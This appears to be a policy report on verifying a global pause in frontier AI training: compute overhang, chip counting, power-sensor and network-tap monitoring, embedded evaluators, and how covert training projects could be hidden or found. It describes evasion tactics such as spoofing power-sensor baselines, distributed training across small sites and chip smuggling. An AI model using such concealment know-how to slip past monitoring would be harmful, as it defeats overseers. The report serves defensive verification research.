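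In Gan's model of countries, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Without a pause, AI takes 18 months to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If everyone stopped research for a year at the start of that period but kept installing chips, compute would quadruple and research would resume at twice its earlier speed. The same progress would then take about 11 months, so under these assumptions the year's pause would delay the final result by only about five months.

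The pause still reduces the danger in this model because safety research continues throughout. A year of that research cuts the risk at any given level of capability by about 64%. Faster progress afterwards removes some of this benefit, but developers still reach the final level with five extra months of safety research, which makes it about a third less dangerous than it would have been. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the difficulty governments would have keeping up with a shorter, faster burst of progress. But the example shows that a pause can be useful even if developers later make up most of the lost time.

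History offers little guidance on overhang. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked at navies between the world wars, when treaties limited warships. The American fleet seemed to show an overhang, and perhaps the Italian, but the other great powers' fleets did not. A commenter on AI Impacts' site argued that AI may differ from most technologies because progress may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper with or without a pause.

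One way to limit an overhang is to slow the growth of its two main sources, as the treaty would by allowing its council to cap chip production and by restricting research. A cap would leave fewer chips for ordinary customers. A ban on training alone would do much less to limit the overhang, because companies would still buy chips to run existing models. Alaga and Schuett note that some safety research, including reinforcement learning from people's judgements, also makes models more capable. They suggest limiting the data and compute for such work during a pause, and setting a maximum acceptable gain in capability.

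The parties could also lift the restrictions gradually, and Finke expects them to raise the compute limit in steps. Tripling the limit every six months would raise it from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in about two years, and the parties could stop again if a new model proved dangerous. Developers would have far more chips than they could use for a single run, but they could use the rest for experiments unless the agreement limited those too.

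A gradual restart is possible only if the parties are still cooperating. A conditional moratorium could end abruptly when one of them cheats, and the others could then immediately use all the chips they had accumulated. The agreement could still require them to restart in steps, but a developer that believed its rival was already training at full speed would have little reason to comply.

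## How could each party check that the others have stopped?

A developer that will pause only while its rivals do must be able to tell whether they have paused. This is hard to tell from outside a data centre, because the same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a banned model the next, and a satellite picture would look the same on both days. A leak or a chance intercept may still reveal a banned run, but verification is a higher standard, since the parties need enough evidence to conclude, with a confidence they have agreed on, that no such run took place.

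Most current designs build on a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, which Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Software built into each AI chip would periodically save a copy of the model's weights during training and calculate a hash of each copy, which is a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing one digit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Inspectors would later collect the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that matched them. Shavit left open how to prove efficiently that a training record was genuine.

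*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. They are whether the chips did the work their owner reported, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the same chips also did unreported work, and whether the owner has other, undeclared chips. A party that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so strong checks on three of the questions cannot make up for a weak one on the fourth. Finding undeclared chips calls for intelligence work more than inspection, but the other three questions concern sites that inspectors can visit.

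### Counting the chips

Under a moratorium, the owner of a site with 100,000 chips might be allowed to run its existing model for customers but not to train a successor. To make this checkable, the owner first declares each chip's serial number and position, and keeps a log of every job with hashes of the code, data and weights. The hashes commit the owner to a fixed record without disclosing the contents. If inspectors later ask about a job, the owner has to produce files that match its hashes.

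Governments could demand such declarations now. However, the chip list reveals how much compute a developer has, information that rivals would like and that could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Inspectors then draw serial numbers at random and look for the matching chips. Suppose the owner has secretly moved 1,000 chips elsewhere, enough to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in 29 days. Each draw has a 1% chance of hitting a missing chip, so 300 draws have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Small removals are much harder to detect. Inspectors would have to look for about 17,000 chips to have the same chance of catching the removal of 16, the most the draft allows at an unmonitored site. An owner with many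 sites could take a few chips from each, so inspectors should sample the country's whole stock rather than test each site separately.

On-site inspection needs no new technology, and seven of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares rely on it. Inspectors would see the hardware and the building's layout but not the data on the chips, and the owner's staff could accompany them everywhere, as hosts do at nuclear sites. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras could record anyone who opened a rack. The drawback is that inspections require a lot of labour.

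Timing a chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method needs some engineering but no new research. It can show that a chip is still in the region, though not which building it is in, and it fails if someone extracts the key.

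### What are the chips computing?

Confirming that every chip is in its rack does not show what the chips are doing, but their electricity use can give a clue. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations thousands of times, which gives a chip's current a recognisable rhythm. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The monitoring software learned only from examples of permitted work, here running a model or standing idle, and flagged anything else. On the test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training, some only five seconds long, among ordinary requests to the model. The software caught all 188 bursts that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier software, which learned from examples of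 banned training, generally did well, but in one case its detection rate fell to 43% against a disguise not included in those examples.

An electrical current sensor reveals little except how busy a chip is, provided both sides have checked it for hidden transmitters. It is far from ready for a real site. The test model had 168 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as a trillion-weight model. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, because a large hidden run should set off thousands of sensors at once.

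The recording of permitted work that the software learns from is a more serious weakness. When Kimpson slipped some training into it, the software could miss hidden training without raising any alarms. Adding training equal to about 5% of one part of the recording hid one form of cheating completely. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips ran during the recording. Reinforcement learning is another problem, because chips that only generate attempts should draw current much as chips serving customers do.

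Inspectors can also use power readings to check the job log. They estimate from the electricity how much computing the chips did, subtract the logged jobs, and ask about the remainder. Baker and colleagues expect such estimates to be imprecise, which matters more if the compute threshold is low. If inspectors couldn't account for 5% of the computing at this site, the gap would equal the work of 5,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in six days. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in the most permissive proposals, would take those chips sixteen years.

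Inspectors could instead monitor the data that enters and leaves the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would calculate a hash of each message and send only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter would give the owner an identical copy of that signal, so the owner could confirm that nothing else was leaking. The device would also rewrite the messages' headers and adjust their timing, because a cheat could hide information in either. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to submit the original messages to a secure facility. Checking 3,200 records would give a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsified one in a thousand, however many records there are.

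Nobody has built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out of the site by cable, but it would not prevent the run itself. A temporary moratorium would need more, because the owner could leave the new model on the site's disks until the pause ended. A trillion weights, at one byte each, also fit on a pocket-sized drive, so guards would have to search people leaving the building.

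Taps on the links between chips could detect training directly. They would intercept a sample of the data the chips exchange, and a trusted computer would compare it with the declared job. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all of this traffic would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre, so it is probably years away. The taps would also collect far more sensitive data than a power sensor does.

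In principle, the chips could supply the evidence. Many already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed environment that even the chip's owner cannot see into. A chip with both features could sign a certificate identifying the code, data and weights it had used without disclosing them. Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic. This would be the most precise way to check compliance, if inspectors could trust the chips.

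Researchers disagree about whether the security features in existing chips could be used for verification. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) see potential for a rapid start with the confidential computing in today's leading chips. Baker and colleagues think those features are probably too easy to hack. They cite 55 flaws that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology, and calculate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Given that security record, Baker and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least where the potential cheat is a government that keeps the chips in its own buildings. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips designed in each other's countries, including Huawei's. Purpose-built features, such as a meter that counts a chip's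 operations, are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of the chips in use had them.

### Recomputing a sample

A careful cheat could forge a consistent log, so inspectors also need to rerun some of the logged work. They pick a logged job at random, such as ten minutes of customer requests from last Tuesday. The owner submits the requests, the model and the settings, and the inspectors confirm that the hashes match those recorded at the time. They then run the model again and compare its answers with the log. For permitted training, they would rerun the training from one saved copy of the weights and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. These checks can show that the logged work is genuine, but they can't rule out unlogged work on the same chips, so inspectors still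 need the power readings.

Even honest runs will rarely match perfectly, because chips round their results and the same sum done in a different order can round differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar check for customers who rent AI services. The check uses hashes to confirm that the files are the right ones, then accepts recomputed numbers that fall within a tolerance. A wider tolerance makes cheating easier to hide. The method divides the work into blocks that separate machines can check at the same time, so a larger sample needs more machines but not more time.

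Rerunning the work takes little computing power. If each record covered ten minutes of one chip's work, a hundred chips could rerun 3,200 records in about five hours. Finding somewhere to do it is much harder, because the developer's weights and its customers' messages would have to be there in usable form. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, maintain and guard. The owner's data and the inspectors' secret tests would go in, and only the results would come out. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply and operate the machines, while the owner controls the exits and cables. Harack and colleagues say that a realistic plan for such a centre still has to be researched, and building one that both American and Chinese intelligence agencies trusted would probably take years.

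### Asking the staff

Whoever runs a secret training project also has to keep the staff quiet. Baker and colleagues count 287 people whom OpenAI credited with work on GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google credited with work on Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government that wanted to cheat would choose loyal staff and keep the group small, and small groups become more practical as AI agents take over more of the research.

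Inspectors could interview engineers separately and look for inconsistencies. A whistleblower programme could also show employees what their employer had declared and offer them anonymity and rewards. It could have them meet inspectors in person regularly, so that a manager could not easily keep a worried employee away. Both measures could begin at short notice. How much the interviews reveal depends on the questions, so the parties would need to agree on a narrow list to keep interviews about training runs from extending to training methods.

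Interviews can also reveal activities that leave little trace in a data centre. Scher and colleagues would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to enforce their proposed limits on AI research. They think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

### How soon could inspections begin?

| Method | What it can show | What it gives away | Readiness |
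|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What the owner admits to having and doing | Number and location of chips | Now |
| On-site inspection | Chips are present, disconnected or switched off | Hardware and building layout | Now |
| Timed replies from chips | Chips are still in the region | Rough location | Months |
| Security features in chips | Which code, data and weights a chip used | Little, if the security holds | Some now, with known flaws; stronger ones in years |
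| Power readings | Activity fits the declared work | How busy the chips are | Months for sensors; longer for a whole site |
| Taps at the site's edge | Messages in and out match the log | Hashes, then sampled messages inside a secure facility | Months for a demonstration |
| Taps between chips | Chips did only the declared work | Sensitive data, inside a secure facility | Years |
| Recomputing a sample | Logged work is genuine | Test results only, if the facility is secure | Years |
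| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Depends on the questions | Now, but reliability is uncertain |

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. They thought new devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work. The 2026 work on power sensors and network taps fits that estimate, but it consists of laboratory tests and a design, and governments have not begun the serious effort required. AI agents may speed up the software work, but they will do less to speed up making sensors and installing them on millions of chips.

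Combining several checks can deter cheating even if none is reliable alone. Three independent checks that each have a 50% chance of detecting a cheat would together have an 87.5% chance, well above the one-third chance that deterred cheating in the simple two-player game. Real checks are not fully independent, though, because one forged log or bribed technician could defeat several of them.

A moratorium that had to start this winter could use blunter rules. *How to Catch a GPU* treats cutting the power as the dependable last resort at any declared site. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off without learning anything about its owner's models, but the owner loses the income from it. A cheaper rule, which inspectors could check by sight, would be to unplug the fast cables that join thousands of chips into one training cluster and leave the links within each rack, which are enough to run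 most models for customers. Ansari notes that such limits may not work for long, because startups have already trained models with up to ten billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are at most a hundredth the size of a trillion-weight model, so the rule might work for a short pause.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Nobody inspects AI companies for compliance with a pause, but a few now let outsiders work inside them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* by 春夏冬 (2026) reports that they can use internal systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require some redactions.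 Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess.

Evaluators had much weaker rights a few months earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information, but decided what non-public information METR could disclose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, under terms that let the company veto the review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

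The closer access soon led to a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is an encouraging precedent, because rivals could rely only on an inspector who was able to contradict the host in public.

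METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, is less encouraging. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know its conclusions but can't fully check the reasons for them. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Under a conditional moratorium, those developers would need convincing, and they would have to take METR's word.

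In October, a METR review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delaying a risk report may do little harm, but a large site could finish a banned run within hours, so a moratorium's inspectors would need the right to raise an alarm immediately.

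Evaluators inside a company would probably notice a large training run, since it would take up much of the company's compute and many people's time. Proving that no run had taken place would be harder, because METR's staff assess risk rather than count chips, and six people cannot watch every data centre a company uses. EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A foreign government would probably want its own inspectors.

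### The missile treaty of 1987

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as an example of rivals who learned to check on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987 and agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline they had eliminated 2,692. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction, and could return at short notice, at first up to twenty times a year. Each side also kept inspectors continuously outside one of the other's missile plants until 2001.

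The Soviet plant in Votkinsk made a long-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed but whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The treaty therefore let American inspectors measure large shipments from the plant and X-ray them, which could distinguish the missiles without exposing every detail of the design. A power sensor that can distinguish training a model from running it for customers would do a similar job in a data centre.

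In 1963 Washington and Moscow were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviets offered three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that each government's number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, and that designers of AI limits will face the same choice. The arms agreements of the 1970s relied mainly on satellites, and American inspectors did not enter Soviet missile bases until 1988. In a statement that Goldstein quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that such verification systems "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust", and says that there will not be that much time for AI.

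Anthropic also considers AI the harder case, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and whoever cheats could take the lead. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missile, so any that inspectors found after the deadline was a violation. Most AI chips would stay in use during a moratorium, so inspectors would have to keep checking what they were used for. A missile's dimensions also reveal much less than a model's weights. The two governments owned all the missiles, whereas private companies own most of the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) adds that governments will probably accept lower inspection costs for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security has been a lower priority, though that could change as the danger becomes more pressing.

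Inspectors of AI development would also have some advantages over Cold War arms inspectors. A chip could sign a message to prove where it was, which a missile could not do. Cold War inspectors also had nothing like a hash, which lets an owner commit to a secret record and later prove that nobody has altered it.

The 1963 negotiators banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors. An AI agreement that followed their example would limit large training runs and the computing clusters needed for them. It would leave out research on better algorithms and companies' use of AI agents in their own laboratories, which are much harder to check.

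## Could a frontier project be hidden?

Inspectors can check only the sites they know about, so a government could evade a moratorium by opening every declared data centre to them and training its next model somewhere else. Anthropic writes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". That is plainly true of the run itself, which from outside looks like any other heavy computing, but less obviously true of the building that houses it. American satellites could count Soviet silos because each one took months of digging in open country, and a large AI site needs more construction than that, as well as enough electricity for a city.

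### What a large project needs

An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Ten thousand chips therefore need about 13 megawatts, and 100,000 need about 130. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the same figure for 100,000 chips. The average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so the larger site draws as much power as 108,000 homes, excluding cooling. The same numbers of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would need about 18 and 180 megawatts, but each B200 does more than twice the work of an H100, so a developer violating the moratorium would need fewer of them.

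Figures for a real site are similar. *Google Omaha*, an entry in a public directory kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts Google's data centre there at the computing power of 199,000 H100s, 237 megawatts and $9 billion. That is about $45,000 for the computing power of one H100, so the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would cost $4.5 billion and the equivalent of 10,000 would cost $450 million. A large state could fairly easily hide the smaller sum in its defence budget.

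The table shows what sites of different sizes could do if each chip again performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is 10^24 FLOP. The descriptions of the three smaller sites come from *How to Catch a GPU*.

| H100s | Power | What shows from above | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 79 years |
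| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers beside a building too small to need them | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | An industrial site with very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 29 days |

### What outsiders can observe

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so large sites can be identified by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence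 agencies presumably have better images, but better images may not solve the problem because small sites use the same cooling equipment as hotels and offices.

Infrared images can show the heat. Baker and colleagues propose combining these images with inspections of suspicious sites, but expect both to work poorly on a well-guarded data centre that is underwater or otherwise concealed. Methods for spotting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel. Other sources can still reveal a site that satellites miss. In 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP listed 207 Chinese AI data centres, with their addresses, computing capacity and the organisations behind them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that one of them was about 30 yards under the sea.

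Researchers can already find many AI data centres without secret sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its directory covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI finds sites through permits, company documents and satellite pictures. Most of the remaining capacity is missing because the directory concentrates on large data centres that opened in 2024 or later, not because it is hidden. The 46% is also a poor guide to the chance of finding a hidden project, because few of the owners in the directory were trying to avoid notice.

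Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because its demand hardly changes at night, when most commercial buildings use much less power. A 2023 estimate, which probably undercounts Chinese sites, found between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check. A site drawing 0.1 megawatts is hard to pick out from millions of ordinary business customers. Foreign investigators would also need the utility's records, which a cheating government would control. That government could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. The reactors on some aircraft carriers, for example, produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. But generators leave traces too. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI looks for data centres using permits for gas turbines, such as those xAI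 installed across the Mississippi border to power a data centre in Memphis.

A data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the companies selling them could disclose their customers. Inspectors could also check a declared site for hidden rooms by comparing it with its building plans, as they do at nuclear plants.

Researchers' behaviour could also reveal a hidden project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that an intelligence service keep lists of the most important Chinese AI researchers and organisations. If thirty of those researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town, that would warrant investigation. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably building a bomb.

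Spies and defectors may become more valuable as AI improves. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but flood the world with disinformation, increasing the need for human sources. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate. Analysts can still badly misread the evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that Western observers have tended to overestimate China's progress in AI. Under a conditional moratorium, such an overestimate could lead every developer to resume the race.

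### Combining weak clues

Suppose satellites, chip records and human sources each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a particular project in any year. The chance that all three miss it in a year is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 66% in one year and about 88% over two.

A site with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. The yearly figure implies only a 9% chance of discovery in any one month, so investigators would have to find the project earlier, while it is buying chips and putting up buildings. If construction took four months, which Finke gives as the fastest so far for a frontier data centre, they would have a 30% chance of noticing before anyone switched the chips on.

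The sources are also less independent than assumed in the calculation. If satellite analysts and spies both rely on a shipping record to know where to look, losing that record weakens all three sources. False alarms are another problem. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, so a method that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 100 to 300 suspects. Inspectors could visit that many if the agreement gives them the right to do so. Without that right, the parties will have long disputes over what the photographs show.

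The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before its Plan A agreement, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. A commenter quotes this estimate from the group's work under *Additional research for Plan A*. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is more reassuring, concluding that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement.

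These are judgements by people who say their own team had different intuitions about covert projects. The decade looks especially doubtful for a moratorium that starts now. According to a reply under *Additional research for Plan A*, hidden projects are much more worrying if the agreement begins after AI has automated a good deal of AI research, which the group now expects in 2027. Plan A also lets licensed developers keep advancing under supervision, so a hidden project would have to catch up with them. Under a moratorium, it would need only to pass the best model that existed when everyone else stopped, though it would have fewer new ideas to copy.

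### The chips that have already gone missing

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling since then is evidence of how well a large state can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

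Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts from indictments and press reports about chips leaving legal supply chains, and gives a median of 530,000. These cases include $2.5 billion worth of chips that American prosecutors say employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, and gives about 700,000. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000, though prosecutors have not proved most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter is detected, but it allows for a range of 10% to 80%.

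Other estimates are lower. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The rough agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS one and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

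Customs records have since provided separate evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Comparing two countries' customs records takes little work and is hard for smugglers to prevent. But this analysis appeared in September 2026, when many of the servers had already been running for a year or more.

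Chips smuggled into China might still be counted under a moratorium. Reselling them is legal there, and one dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Many are probably in commercial data centres whose owners would declare them if Beijing required it. But the smuggling shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can cross a border despite US export controls, and a government that wanted a secret stockpile would have much better resources than those dealers.

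*How to Catch a GPU* examines the world's stock of advanced AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, and further work could probably trace much of the remainder. Roughly a million chips would then have no known owner, which sets a rough but worryingly high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

New chips should be easier to track than old ones. About 90% of the most advanced chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Three companies make the fast memory they need, and one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today, although China's own chip industry complicates tracking. If inspectors counted every new chip as it left the factory, a cheat would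 have to rely on chips it had hidden before the agreement, which would wear out and become outdated.

The longer a moratorium is delayed, the harder the first count of chips will be. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, and that Broadcom shipped chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If 1% of those chips went unaccounted for, they could supply two sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

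### Smaller projects, spread more widely

Algorithmic progress is one of two trends making projects easier to hide. According to estimates Barnett collected, it cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. It would then be close to the size at which satellites can no longer reliably detect it.

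More efficient chips further reduce the power a project needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Combined with the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, that would cut the power needed for a 130-megawatt project to 10 megawatts in about twenty months. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 on 395 megawatts, less than half the power it now uses per H100-equivalent.

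A developer that cheats benefits from better chips only if it can get them, so tracking new chips would also help. Ideas are much harder to contain. In the words of one reply under *Additional research for Plan A*, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't".

The second trend is distributed training, in which many separate sites train one model together. Chips in an ordinary cluster exchange data constantly over very fast cables. In the newer methods, each site works alone for a while, then sends the others a summary of how its copy of the model has changed, compressed enough for an internet connection to carry. In early 2025, *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) described tests of one such method on models of up to 4 billion weights, with results about as good as those of conventional training. The Covenant-72B run, reported in March 2026 as the largest of its kind up to then,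 trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the draft treaty's limit. This is less than a hundredth of the compute for the trillion-weight run worked out at the start of this report, but well beyond a laboratory demonstration.

If 100 sites held 1,000 chips each, no single site would stand out in a satellite picture or an electricity bill. But the project would have 100 landlords, 100 sets of local staff, and a lot of regular traffic between buildings. If each site had only a 2% chance per year of attracting attention, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 87%, and investigators who found one could start looking for the others. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty,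 concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI has an interest in showing that its treaty would work, and the paper's conclusion depends on investigators having the powers that the treaty would give them. Still, splitting up a project mainly hinders a search for buildings, and does much less to hinder a search for chips or for people willing to talk.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

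In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines but secretly worked on biological weapons. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of its equipment also had innocent uses, so satellite pictures of its buildings could support suspicions but not confirm them. An AI data centre would pose the same difficulty.

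In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government publicly doubted this the next year, but some respected Western scientists found it plausible, and nobody could go and check. The first detailed account of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a senior insider came only in 1989, when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and scientists who then visited the city showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

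So a project far bigger than any AI laboratory ran for some fifteen years before the West had a good inside source. This should lower confidence in whistleblowers, at least in a closed state where most employees know only their own part of the work and leaving the country is difficult. Foreign governments did detect signs of the project, but they could not prove it existed without inspections.

Distrust also contributed to the cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the United States when it said in 1969 that it was giving up biological weapons. The United States had stopped its offensive programme, but it could not prove this in a way Moscow would accept.

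A frontier AI project may be harder to hide than Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. Biopreparat could grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, using equipment that any drug company might buy, but an AI project would need chips, which can't be grown. A moratorium could also give inspectors the right to visit suspicious sites, which the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not.

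### How large a project could stay hidden?

Foreign governments would probably detect a new site with 100,000 chips, most likely during construction. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out hiding a site that large, but it would take an exceptional effort by a state that had begun stockpiling chips before the agreement. Satellites should find an undisguised site with 10,000 chips, but a careful government might keep a site of that size secret for a year or two. Below about 1,000 chips, photographs and power records are nearly useless, and discovery would depend on chip records or on somebody talking.

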